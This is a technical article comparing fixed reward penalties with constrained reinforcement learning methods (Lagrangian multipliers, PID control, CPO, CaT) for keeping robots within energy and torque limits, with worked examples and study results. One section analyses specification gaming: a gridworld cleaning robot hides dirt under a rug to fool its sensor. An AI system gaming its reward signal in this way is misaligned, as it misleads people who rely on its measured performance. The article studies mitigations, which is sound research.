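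Penalties and bonuses can also interact through the length of an episode. In *Learning Energy-Efficient Air--Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain*, the robot with wheels and propellers received a reward at every step for staying upright and using its propellers well. Reaching the goal ended the episode and stopped these rewards, so a policy could score better by lingering near the goal. The designers compensated by adding 9 points to the goal reward for every time step left.

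### Energy penalties that worked

A weighted sum can produce very good behaviour when the rest of the reward precisely defines the task. In the best-known example, *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a 12-kilogram four-legged robot using only a reward for moving straight ahead at a set speed, a reward for staying upright, and a penalty of 0.04 times mechanical power. They gave it no examples of how animals move.

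The robot learned to walk when trained at 0.375 metres per second, to trot at 0.9, with diagonally opposite legs moving together, and to bound at 1.5, with all four feet leaving the ground. Biologists compare the gaits of animals of different sizes by the Froude number, *v*²/(*g* · *h*), where *v* is speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *h* the height of the hip. The robot's values for the three gaits were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, close to the values of about 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 at which sheep change gait.

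In simulation, the learned walk used 30.7 units of energy per metre, compared with 87.0 for a conventional controller that did not optimise the whole movement for energy. At the highest speed the difference was small, 90.7 against 93.9. Without the energy penalty, the robot tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency, which could burn out real motors.

The energy weight was the same at all three speeds, which seems to contradict the experience with the simulated dog. The explanation is probably that the reward for speed subtracted 20 points for each metre per second of error. Walking 0.1 metres per second too slowly therefore lost the robot 2 points per step, and at 0.04 points per watt, it would have had to save 50 watts to make up for that. Slowing down would have lost more points than it saved, so the penalty mostly affected how the robot moved its legs. The researchers also scaled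 the bonus for staying upright with the target speed, so the balance between the terms changed a little from one gait to the next.

The penalty alone did not produce these gaits. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in tilted, unstable movement, so Fu and colleagues had to train on slightly uneven terrain. A single policy trained at random speeds learned only to walk and trot, and it kept trotting at speeds where trotting wasted energy. To get smooth changes of gait, the team trained a separate policy for each of the three speeds, then used these to teach a fourth.

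Early in training, the robot learned to stand still, which used very little energy. It later began to walk because of the reward for speed. In the experiments by Seyde and colleagues described earlier, rewards were rare, and agents with effort penalties never learned to do more than stay still. Some designers avoid this problem by adding the penalty late in training. The robot with wheels and propellers trained for 1,900 rounds without an energy penalty, until it had learned to climb steps, and then for 4,000 more with one.

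### Preferences and requirements

The third complaint by Ramirez and colleagues is about accountability. Anyone can check whether a robot stays within a limit of 65 Wh, and raising the limit to 100 is a visible decision. In a weighted sum, the figure of 65 appears nowhere. Lowering the delivery robot's penalty weight from 0.07 to 0.06 looks like a minor adjustment, but it multiplies energy use by two and a half. The researchers' own example is a language model that must never give an unsafe answer. If unsafe answers are only penalized, the model may give a few in return for being slightly more helpful, and nobody has to state that this trade was made.

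This complaint is partly about how people work, since an operator can write down a limit, train with a penalty and then check the result against the limit. But training with a penalty doesn't require anyone to set a limit or check it, and the delivery robot example shows how large an unnoticed change can be.

Ramirez and colleagues object to adding a non-negotiable requirement to the objective as a penalty with a fixed weight. They accept penalties for soft preferences, for quantities that form one objective among several, and for proxies without a clear threshold, where a hard limit would be more precise than the problem justifies. Their criticism does not extend to classical penalty methods, which penalize only the amount by which a solution exceeds a limit.

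By this rule, most of the wear penalties in the previous section can remain penalties. Nobody knows how much change in the commands a gearbox will tolerate, so a limit on the action rate would be arbitrary. Battery charge does have a natural limit.

They also consider the practical objections that a weighted sum fits into existing software, needs no additional variables, and often gives an acceptable result after moderate tuning. For example, *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), which proposes weights that adapt during training, reports that a fixed penalty kept a simulated four-legged robot within its body-tilt limits throughout learning. Trained on speed alone, the robot tilted by more than 30 degrees and had an estimated 85% probability of breaking the limits.

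Training with limits can also oscillate or diverge. The simplest method for adjusting the weight fails even on the cosine example unless the designer damps the adjustments. A model that meets a limit on its training data may violate it on new data.

Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalised training faces the same noisy data and irregular objectives, and that a requirement met through a penalty is no more likely to hold on new data. Their reply is convincing when the operator cannot give up the requirement, but less so for someone who only wants a smoother gait. That person has no particular level to reach and would gain little from a more complicated training procedure.

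### When the penalty targets a loophole

Designers also use penalties to prevent reward hacking, also called specification gaming. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), a simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 squares, four of which are dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug. The robot is rewarded for every square that does not look dirty to a cheap sensor, which cannot distinguish covered dirt from removed dirt.

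The robot trained on the sensor's reward alone covered two of the dirty squares and delivered nothing to the bin, yet it scored 23 out of a possible 24. Osei then subtracted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The robot trained with these deductions also scored 23, but it covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. This method is a penalty because the weight stays fixed throughout, although Osei calls it a constrained method.

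Unusually, the right weight can be calculated here. The table shows what each piece of dirt contributes, depending on what happens to it.

| Outcome | Sensor reward | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up but not delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the sensor reward equals the true reward plus the cost, so subtracting the cost with a weight of exactly 1 recovers the true reward. Covering dirt still earns points if the weight is smaller, and loses points if it is larger, as Osei's is. A weight of 1 works because the cost is exactly the error in the reward, in the same units. Energy and deliveries are not related in this way, so the weight for the delivery robot remains a matter of judgement.

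The experiment is weak evidence for what a penalty can achieve by itself. It used only one grid layout, and the penalised robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500. Half of each of its training batches came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, newer data gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true performance fell back towards the first robot's even though the penalty remained.

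The penalty did not completely remove the unwanted behaviour either. Osei reports that the final robot neither covered nor abandoned any dirt, but also records a total cost of 1 for its final run, so the robot must have ended that run still carrying a piece of dirt. A strict cap on the cost would give a stronger guarantee. If the robot can never incur a cost above *K* in an episode, its true reward in every episode is at least the sensor reward minus *K*. Osei proves this but did not train a robot under such a cap.

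## How does training hold an agent to a limit?

An operator who wants the delivery robot to average at most 70 Wh per mission can put that limit directly into the problem instead of guessing a penalty weight. Training then sets the weight. The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021, first published in 1999).

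A CMDP is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one or more costs added, each with a limit *d*. Let *J*(π) be the expected return of a policy π, and let *J*ᵢ(π) be its expected total for cost *i*, discounted in the same way. The problem is to

maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*ᵢ(π) ≤ *d*ᵢ for every cost *i*.

A policy is feasible if it stays within every limit. With a limit of 70 Wh, Idle, Slow and Medium are feasible and Fast is not. But the limit applies to average energy use, so the robot can toss a coin before each mission to choose between Slow and Fast. It then averages 70 Wh and 8 deliveries per mission, one delivery more than Medium, and no other mixture within the limit does better.

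Extra limits on heat or noise would add little randomness to the agent's policy. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with *M* limits, some optimal policy uses at most *M* more actions than a policy that never randomises.

### From a limit to a price

Most algorithms combine the return and the limit in one score, the Lagrangian:

*L*(π, λ) = *J*(π) − λ · (*J*c(π) − *d*), with λ ≥ 0

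Here *J*c is the expected total cost, and the multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost lowers the score. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses λ to make the score as low as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower the score indefinitely by raising λ. If the policy keeps the limit, the opponent can do no better than setting λ to zero, and the score equals the return. The policy that scores highest against this opponent is therefore the feasible policy with the highest return.

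Algorithms instead fix the multiplier (the weight on resource use) first and then train a policy for it. With the multiplier fixed, the problem is the same as training with a fixed penalty. The best policy that stays within the limit scores at least its own return at every multiplier, because any unused budget adds to the score. The highest score at a given multiplier is therefore an upper bound on the return the robot can achieve within the limit. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that gives the lowest bound.

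The table gives the delivery robot's scores, which are deliveries minus λ times the energy above 70 Wh.

| Policy | λ = 0.05 | λ = 1/15 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Slow | 7.5 | 8 | 9 |
| Medium | 7.25 | 7.33 | 7.5 |
| Fast | 8.5 | 8 | 7 |
| Upper bound | 8.5 | 8 | 9 |

The lowest bound is 8 deliveries, at a penalty of 1/15 of a delivery per watt-hour, and the coin toss achieves exactly 8. The operator can also use this penalty to work out what a looser limit would be worth. Another 15 Wh per mission would allow one more delivery on average, which the operator can compare with the price of a bigger battery.

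### When the bound is exact

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest upper bound and the best return within the limit. If it were large, a search for the right penalty weight could end far from the right policy. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is zero if the reward and the limited quantities are bounded and at least one policy keeps every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). Slow keeps the limit with 30 Wh to spare, so the second condition holds here.

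The proof depends on how the best achievable return changes with the limit. The achievable returns form a convex set, as the previous section explained, so for any mixture of the best policies for two different limits, some single policy achieves the same returns. The best return for a limit halfway between the two is therefore at least the average of their best returns. This makes the graph of the best return against the limit concave, so at every point a straight line touches it from above, and the slope of that line is the multiplier.

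This result requires randomisation. If the robot had to use the same policy on every mission, its best choice would be Medium, with 7 deliveries. The bound would still be 8, leaving a gap of one delivery.

The room to spare also limits how large the optimal multiplier can be. Ding and colleagues bound it by taking any policy with room to spare and dividing the return it gives up, compared with the best feasible policy, by that room. For Slow, the bound is (8 − 6)/30, or 1/15. When every feasible policy is close to the limit, the bound is loose and the multiplier may have to become very large. When no policy is feasible, the multiplier rises forever, as a later section discusses.

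Neural networks cannot represent every policy, so Paternain and colleagues extend the theorem. If a network can approximate any policy to within an error ε, the gap is at most proportional to ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε when γ is 0.99. They tested this on a grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, avoiding the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap almost vanished when they solved for the best policy exactly at each weight on the constraint. It grew as they made the policy coarser by making groups of squares share the same action probabilities, and the coarsest agents never learned a successful route.

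They also admit that most commonly used networks do not meet the assumption, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A single bell curve cannot represent an equal chance of choosing either of two very different movements.

The result can fail when the operator is unsure how the environment behaves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the limit must hold for a range of transition probabilities. The gap in that example is greater than zero unless the range shrinks to a single value. An operator who wants the energy limit to hold on any floor surface may face this problem.

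### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from the zero gap that a constrained problem is no harder than an unconstrained one, apart from the "relatively simple task" of finding the multipliers. The most common way to find them is PPO-Lagrangian, which builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy through small, bounded updates. Each round of training has five steps.

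1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the software records the reward and the cost at every step.
2. One critic predicts future reward and another predicts future cost. Comparing their predictions with the results gives each action a reward advantage *A*r and a cost advantage *A*c, which measure how much more reward or cost than expected followed the action.
3. The software combines the two into (*A*r − λ*A*c)/(1 + λ). The division keeps the updates to a similar size when λ is large.
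4. PPO makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely. It ignores any incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, often 20%.
5. The multiplier moves by the measured violation: λ becomes λ + η(*J*c − *d*), or zero if that is negative. The step size η is a small number chosen in advance.

Suppose a shortcut yields half a delivery more than expected and uses 5 Wh more energy than expected. At λ = 1/15, its combined advantage is 0.5 − 5/15, or about 0.17, so training makes the robot take the shortcut more often. At λ = 0.12, the combined advantage is 0.5 − 0.12 × 5, or −0.1, so training makes the robot take it less often.

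*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses two critics because the multiplier λ may change quickly. If a single critic predicted the penalised reward, each change in λ would make its predictions out of date.

In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) used a single critic, PPO and a slowly changing multiplier. They wanted to prolong the life of motors in six simulated robots, so they limited average torque to 25%. Five robots ended between 24% and 26.7%, three of them slightly over the limit, and the sixth ended at 15.2%.

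The two-legged walker's reward fell from 3,364 to 592 when it was trained with the torque limit, even though it had averaged 24.6% torque without the limit, which was already within it. Training with the limit also slightly increased the torque it used. A multiplier that rises early in training, while a robot is still flailing, may push the robot into a poor gait that it never unlearns.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

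The basic difficulty is that training can meet the limit on average without settling on one policy, as the delivery robot shows. Suppose that η is 0.001 and that each round finds the best policy for the current price. At a price of 0 the robot learns Fast, which is 30 Wh over the limit, so the price rises by 0.03. The robot still learns Fast at 0.03 and 0.06, but at 0.09 the price is above 1/15 and the robot switches to Slow. Slow is 30 Wh under the limit, so the price drops back to 0.06 and the robot returns to Fast. The two policies alternate from then on. Averaged over the rounds, the robot uses about 70 Wh and makes about 8 deliveries, as the theory predicts. But each round produces either Fast or Slow, so an operator who stops training and installs the latest policy gets one or the other. A smaller η narrows the swings in price, but the robot still switches between the same two policies.

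Ding and colleagues point out that many convergence guarantees for these methods apply to an average over training or to a mixture of all past policies, rather than to the latest policy. They present two methods whose latest policy converges to the optimum. One of them rewards some randomness in the policy and damps the multiplier. Training with a slightly stricter limit can keep the final policy fully within the original one.

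A neural network changes gradually, so its cost rises and falls in waves. Stooke and colleagues explain these waves with control theory. The standard update to the multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost has come back down to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost itself peaked. The penalty is therefore strongest when the agent no longer needs correcting, and the cost falls well below the limit. The multiplier then shrinks until the cost has climbed back up to the limit, and the cycle repeats.

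Their remedy is a PID controller (for proportional, integral and derivative), a standard device in engineering:

λ = *K*P · Δ + *K*I · *I* + *K*D · ∂, or zero if this is negative

Here Δ is the present violation *J*c − *d*, *I* is the running sum of violations (never below zero), and ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The designer sets the three *K*s, which control the strength of each term. Suppose the robot's energy use falls from 100 to 80 to 70 Wh over three rounds. With *K*I at 0.001 and no other terms, the multiplier is 0.03, 0.04 and 0.04. Adding a proportional term with *K*P at 0.002 gives 0.09, 0.06 and 0.04, so the penalty is strong at once and eases as the cost falls. The derivative term acts whenever energy use is rising, even below the limit.

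Stooke and colleagues tested this in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals and incur a cost for touching hazards. The standard method oscillated or overshot in most of the environments. With a four-legged robot and cost limits from 50 to 200, the proportional term damped the oscillations while the return stayed high. Raising *K*I alone also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the return was lower. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

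Like a fixed weight, the right multiplier depends on the units of the reward and the cost, and training takes longer to reach a larger one. Rescaling the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's made training almost identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

### Other ways to keep an average within its limit

Several methods don't use a multiplier. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO, 2017) estimates how a small change to the policy would affect return and cost. It then picks the change with the highest estimated return among those that keep the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one, inside a "trust region". If the limit is 70 Wh and a delivery robot averages 64 Wh, one update could raise its estimated use by at most 6 Wh.

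Both estimates use data from the current policy only. They match the true values and slopes at that policy, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, but become unreliable further away. In theory, a robot that starts within the limit stays there throughout training, which matters if it trains on real hardware. The version with that guarantee takes very small steps, so CPO uses an approximation, under which the robot may slightly exceed the limit. Each update also requires more computation than PPO's. Stooke and colleagues note that in an earlier comparison on Safety Gym, simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

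*IPO* (2019) adds a logarithmic barrier, log(*d* − *J*c)/*t*, to PPO's objective. The barrier term falls towards minus infinity as the cost *J*c approaches the limit *d*, and *t* controls how sharply it falls. For the delivery robot, using another watt-hour lowers the term by about 1/(*t* × remaining budget). With *t* = 20, this is 0.005 of a delivery when 10 Wh remain and 0.05 when 1 Wh remains. At 0.75 Wh remaining, it reaches 1/15 of a delivery, which is what the robot gains from another watt-hour, so the best average energy use is 69.25 Wh. A larger *t* brings the robot closer to the limit but makes the barrier steeper. The logarithm is undefined once the cost exceeds the limit, so training has to start with a feasible policy, and a noisy cost estimate can still cross the limit later.

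*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), or P3O, penalises only violations, by subtracting κ · max(0, *J*c − *d*), which is zero when the cost *J*c is within the limit *d*. If κ is above 1/15, each watt-hour beyond 70 loses the delivery robot more than it gains. With κ at 0.1, Fast scores 10 − 3 = 7, below the coin toss at 8. With κ at 0.05, Fast scores 8.5 and beats the coin toss. Any sufficiently large κ makes the coin toss the best choice, whereas an ordinary penalty leaves a tie even at the exact weight. In practice, though, a very large κ magnifies errors in the cost estimate.

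Some later penalties also reward the agent for staying below the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that if this reward keeps growing with distance from the limit, the agent may become so cautious that it never reaches its goal. The paper's own penalty levels off instead.

*CRPO* (2020) checks the cost in each round and updates the policy to raise the reward if the cost is within the limit, or to lower the cost if it isn't. Its guaranteed violation of the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T* over *T* rounds, compared with 1/*T*^(1/4) for an earlier Lagrangian method. Cutting that violation to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many rounds with CRPO and 10,000 times as many with the Lagrangian method.

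The newest comparison, *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), still describes slow multipliers as a known weakness. Its method keeps the multiplier but adds an immediate correction whenever the agent breaks the limit. To avoid overshooting, the correction is weaker where a small change in the policy has a large effect on the cost. The paper compares twelve methods on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. The table gives the return and, in brackets, the cost for four of the tasks, both averaged over the end of training. In the first two, the robot has to move without going too fast, and in the others it has to avoid unsafe areas.

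| Method | Ant | Hopper | Car to goal | Point to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 (24.3) | 607 (22.6) | 27.7 (26.8) | 21.8 (22.0) |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 3,190 (25.3) | 1,579 (21.4) | 6.2 (24.6) | 6.4 (25.1) |
| CPO | 3,056 (19.6) | 1,639 (28.1) | 26.7 (27.4) | 22.6 (26.9) |
| IPO | 3,124 (26.6) | 186 (27.1) | 27.4 (27.1) | 23.4 (27.5) |
| CSPO | 3,232 (24.5) | 1,692 (7.1) | 27.1 (24.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |

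IPO ended above the limit on eight of the nine tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian on four. The PID multiplier helped the hopper a lot but did badly on the two navigation tasks, so its success in Safety Gym does not seem to carry over to every setting. CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, although with one value of its main parameter for walking and another for navigation. It also left much of the budget unused on some tasks. On a running task outside the table, the PID version stayed within the limit and earned a return of 2,798, against 2,008 for CSPO.

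### What an average hides

A method can succeed on all these measures and still leave the delivery robot stranded. If the 70 Wh limit comes from an electricity bill, the best policy is the coin toss between Slow and Fast, which averages 8 deliveries. If the limit comes from a battery that holds 70 Wh, the coin toss leaves the robot without charge on half its missions, because the average of 8 depends on energy the battery can't supply. The best policy that always gets the robot home is then Medium, with 7 deliveries.

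The same thing can happen without a coin toss. An ordinary problem can have one policy that is best from every starting point, but a CMDP often has no such policy, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows with a two-state example. This is because staying under the limit from easy starts can make up for exceeding it from hard ones. A robot with many short routes could keep its average energy use within the limit even if its battery ran out on every long route.

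Discounting distorts the budget too. With γ at 0.99, a watt-hour the robot uses at step 500 counts as less than 0.01 Wh, although it drains the battery as much as any other. Stooke and colleagues therefore apply the limit to the undiscounted total for each episode. Tessler and colleagues train the critic on discounted penalties, which are easier to predict, but adjust the multiplier using the quantity the operator wants to limit.

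A designer can turn a limit on each mission into a limit on an average. The designer scores each mission 1 if it uses more than 70 Wh and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the share of missions that go over. Tessler and colleagues used this method to limit a simulated Mars rover's chance of crashing. With a stricter limit, the rover took a longer path past fewer rocks.

However, the signal is sparse. At a failure rate of 1%, a batch of 100 missions contains one failure on average, and often none. If the operator allows no failures at all, no policy can have a failure rate below the limit, so Slater's condition fails.

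Other limits apply at every step. A brief peak in torque can overheat a motor's windings or strip a gear, even if the average torque over the mission is low. Tessler and colleagues' limit on average torque would allow such peaks.

### Random termination

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, developed a simple method for limits of this kind. CaT stands for "constraints as terminations". Whenever the robot breaks a limit, the training software treats the episode as if it might end there, with a probability δ that grows with the violation:

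δ = *p* · (violation / largest recent violation)

Here *p* is the highest probability the designer allows for that limit. If the robot breaks several limits at once, the largest δ applies. The simulated robot keeps moving, but the learning algorithm multiplies the reward from that step onwards by 1 − δ. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, so its expected future reward is 100. A violation with δ = 0.25 then reduces that reward by 25 points.

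In Constraints as Terminations (CaT), violating a limit always removes a share of the future reward, so the designer does not have to choose reward weights to balance torque against speed. Rewards must not be negative, or the robot could gain by ending the episode. CaT needs no Lagrange multiplier or cost critic, and adds only a few lines of code to PPO. But the operator cannot directly set a permitted violation rate, such as 1% of the time, because the rate results from the chosen termination probabilities.

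The team trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot, with more than 60 limits, including 3 N·m of torque for each joint and 50 newtons of force on each foot. For foot forces and collisions of the knees or body, *p* was 1 from the start. For the other limits, including torque, *p* rose from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so the robot could explore before it had to comply. The table gives the results for walking on flat ground in simulation, averaged over four training runs.

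| Method | Total reward | Time above the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 682.9 | 0.5% |
| Version of P3O | 593.2 | 8% |
| *p* = 1 for every limit from the start | 0 | – |
| Certain termination at any violation | 0 | – |

The robot learned nothing in the last two rows. An untrained robot always breaks some limit, so strict termination removes the reward before the robot can discover what earns it. Because every violation triggers termination, the robot also cannot learn that a small violation is better than a large one. The comparison with P3O is less conclusive. Chane-Sane and colleagues wrote the P3O version themselves, and had to turn two of the limits into rewards because it struggled to learn otherwise.

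A real robot trained with CaT succeeded in 79.4% of attempts to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. It often would not climb the stairs sideways. When the team also expressed the target speed as a limit, success rose to 90.6%, but the time above the torque limit rose to 1.7%. The limits still competed with one another, and the designers' choice of what to reward and what to limit affected the outcome.

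Another version applied limits on walking style, such as keeping the body level, on every surface, not just on flat ground. Success fell to 34.4%, since a robot cannot climb a high platform without tilting.

A limit also protects only the parts it covers. *SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) extended CaT to a robot that steers by camera. In simulation, its torque violations stayed below 4% on most courses. The real robot climbed 40-centimetre steps, one and a half times its height, and leapt over gaps. It stayed within its motors' limits but damaged its batteries, probably by drawing more current than they could safely supply. The simulation did not include battery current, and the training set no limit on it.

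## Do limits work better than penalties on robots?

Experiments on robots have reported large advantages for limits over penalties. In theory, though, the best policy under a limit on the average of some quantity is also optimal under a penalty on that quantity with the right weight. If a robot does much better with a limit, the likely reasons are that nobody found the right weight, that the penalty measured something different from the limit, or that changing the weight during training helped.

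### A power budget for underwater vehicles

In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Tao and Liu (2026) trained controllers for three simulated vehicles. The BlueROV has six thrusters, the BlueROV-Heavy has eight, and the HAUV has tilting propellers and can work in air and water. Each vehicle had to hover at a set position and follow a figure-eight, a circle and a spiral, which makes twelve settings.

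In each setting, the researchers trained three policies with the same network, task reward and amount of training. One learned from the task reward alone. Another received a bonus at every step for keeping its commands small:

*w* · e^(−‖*a*‖)

Here ‖*a*‖ is the size of the thruster commands (the square root of the sum of their squares). The bonus works as an effort penalty because larger commands earn less of it. The last policy had no bonus. Instead, PPO-Lagrangian enforced a limit, in watts, on its average thruster power. The simulator calculated this power from each thruster's force, using a curve fitted to the thruster's data sheet.

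The policy with the limit drew the least power in all twelve settings, 14% to 65% less than the task-only policy. It also had the smoothest commands in ten of them. The penalty lowered power by up to 12% in six settings and raised it by up to 17% in the other six. The table gives average power and success rate for four settings.

| Setting | Task only | Penalty | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAUV, hover | 1,908 W, 71% | 2,029 W, 18% | 751 W, 56% |
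| HAUV, spiral | 2,378 W, 99% | 2,105 W, 97% | 834 W, 100% |
| BlueROV-Heavy, spiral | 1,912 W, 99% | 2,243 W, 100% | 1,645 W, 100% |
| BlueROV, figure-eight | 2,054 W, 71% | 2,027 W, 72% | 1,664 W, 92% |

The savings were largest on the HAUV, at 49% to 65%. Wang and colleagues explain that it has the most excess thrust, so a policy trained only on the task could waste more on it than on the other robots.

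Success rates mostly stayed level or rose, but they don't reflect a small loss of accuracy on the BlueROV-Heavy. Its average tracking error was a third to a half higher with the limit on all three paths. On the figure-eight, it rose from 6 to 9 centimetres, although errors varied a lot between episodes.

Hovering with the HAUV is the hard case for limits, because the task-only policy held its position with strong corrections that needed more power than the budget allowed. The limited policy therefore succeeded less often, but if attempts last equally long, it used about half as much energy per successful attempt as the task-only policy. That suits an operator who can try again, but not one who has to hold the vehicle steady beside a pipeline. The penalised policy used more power than either alternative and failed far more often.

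### Why did the underwater penalty fail?

Wang and colleagues conclude that how energy enters the objective matters more than whether it does, and that the benefit comes from an adaptive multiplier. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they penalized the size of the commands but limited power, so the measure changed along with the formulation.

The measure alone could explain much of the failure. If all eight thrusters of a vehicle receive the same command and thrust is proportional to that command, the curve in the study implies that power use grows roughly as the command raised to the exponent 1.6.

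| Command to every thruster | Bonus | Power, compared with full |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.06*w* | 100% |
| Half | 0.24*w* | 33% |
| One tenth | 0.75*w* | 3% |

Cutting a thruster's command from full to half saves two-thirds of the power but raises the bonus by only 0.18*w*. Cutting it from half to one tenth saves less than half as much power but raises the bonus by 0.51*w*. The incentive to save power is therefore weakest at high commands, where the thrusters use most of their energy. The bonus is also the same in both directions, although a thruster needs more power to produce the same force in reverse.

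Wang and colleagues give the mismatch as one of two reasons why the penalty was unreliable. They also acknowledge in their introduction that a limit changes how an operator selects a trade-off, but not which trade-offs are reachable. If so, a policy trained with a fixed-weight penalty on measured power should be able to come close to the limited policy's results. Training that policy, and another with a limit on command size, would show how much of the difference came from the choice of measure.

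The paper also leaves unclear how much effort went into choosing the penalty weight. It describes the weight in one place as chosen by hand for each vehicle and task, and in another as a single weight that cannot suit them all, and it gives no value. For the hovering HAUV, a weight of zero, which gives the task-only policy, would have used less power and succeeded more often. Even a short search would have ruled out the weight that produced the 18% success rate.

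The paper doesn't state the budgets either. This is a serious omission, because the main attraction of a limit is that an operator can set a power level in watts and get it. The limited policies drew between 751 and 1,746 W, so a single budget cannot have matched all of them. If each setting had its own budget, someone had to choose twelve budgets. The training curves are indirect evidence that the policies met their budgets, because the multiplier rose, fell and then settled, and under the update rule it falls only when power is below the budget. But nobody can check how close the policies came without knowing the budgets.

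Wang and colleagues also do not report how many times they trained each policy. Their margins of error describe the spread over ten test episodes, so they reflect different starting positions but not differences between training runs. The number of tests is uncertain too, because a success rate of 71% cannot come from ten episodes. By contrast, Chu, Huang and colleagues (2025), who introduced the simulator in *MarineGym*, repeated each training run with several random seeds and tested policies over 500 trials when they measured robustness.

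Luck is unlikely to explain twelve wins out of twelve, especially where power fell by more than half, but it could explain some of the smaller differences between the penalty and the task-only policy. All the results come from simulation.

### An energy limit for a walking humanoid

*ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with the measure by using the motors' mechanical power, with braking counted as positive, for both the penalty and the limit. The study used BRUCE, a humanoid robot that is 70 centimetres tall and weighs 4.8 kilograms.

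For walking at 0.1 metres per second, the team limited energy use to 60 joules per 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 watts. They also limited asymmetry, because a robot with only the energy limit walked unnaturally. To measure asymmetry, they swapped left and right in the robot's observations and checked whether the policy's commands swapped too. The average mismatch had to stay below 0.05.

The team first compared four constrained methods, with ten training runs each. With PPO-Lagrangian, energy use settled at 60 joules and the robot stayed upright for nearly the whole episode. P3O also stayed within both limits but learned more slowly. IPO exceeded the energy limit at one setting of its main parameter. At ten times that setting, it stayed within the limit, but episodes became shorter. CRPO could stay within the limits, but its training was unstable, probably because it constantly switched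 between reward and cost.

They then trained ordinary PPO with nine different energy weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, again with ten runs each. Small weights saved too little energy, and large ones made the robot fall often. The team considered none of the resulting balances satisfactory. This is a much stronger test of penalties than the underwater study's, because it used the right measure and searched across a range of weights.

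Finally, the team compared three controllers on the physical robot. One used model predictive control, a conventional method that repeatedly uses a model of the robot to plan its next short stretch of movement. The table shows averages over ten runs of ten seconds each.

| Controller | Speed | Motor power |
|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control | 0.124 m/s | 9.12 W |
| PPO with a penalty | 0.126 m/s | 3.91 W |
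| ECO | 0.122 m/s | 1.75 W |

Huang and colleagues report that, on hardware, PPO used about 2.3 times as much energy as ECO, and model predictive control used 6 times as much. These ratios come from a graph of energy use over time in single runs; the averages in their table give ratios of 2.2 and 5.2. In simulation the ratios were smaller, at about 1.4 and 3. The team selected hardware runs with similar speeds from a larger set, and did not report which of the nine penalty weights the PPO robot used. If that weight was low, a better-tuned penalty might have reduced the difference between PPO and ECO.

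The ECO robot walked with straighter knees and lighter steps, and its body bobbed less. Despite the energy saving, it withstood pushes in simulation about as well as PPO and better than model predictive control.

The robot also mostly kept to its power limits outside the simulator it had trained in. At the lowest speed, where the limit was 2.5 watts, it averaged between 2.0 and 2.4 watts in three simulators. At 0.2 metres per second, where the limit was 3.3 watts, it used 2.8 watts in two of the simulators but 3.5 in the third. A policy that stays within its limit in training can therefore exceed it when the physics changes slightly.

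### The search for a limit

ECO still required tuning, because the team had to choose the energy limit. A robot trained with PPO used about 100 joules, so they tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and chose 60 as the best compromise between saving energy and staying upright. They note that a finer search could have found a stable policy at about 50 joules. Faster walking needed limits of 70 and 80 joules, and the team based the asymmetry limit on the PPO robot's results.

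The five limits were not many fewer than the nine weights, but they were easier to choose because the PPO robot's energy use gave a sensible upper end for the search. The result of each run was also more predictable. Training reached about 60 joules with multiplier step sizes that differed by a factor of 100, so the step size hardly mattered.

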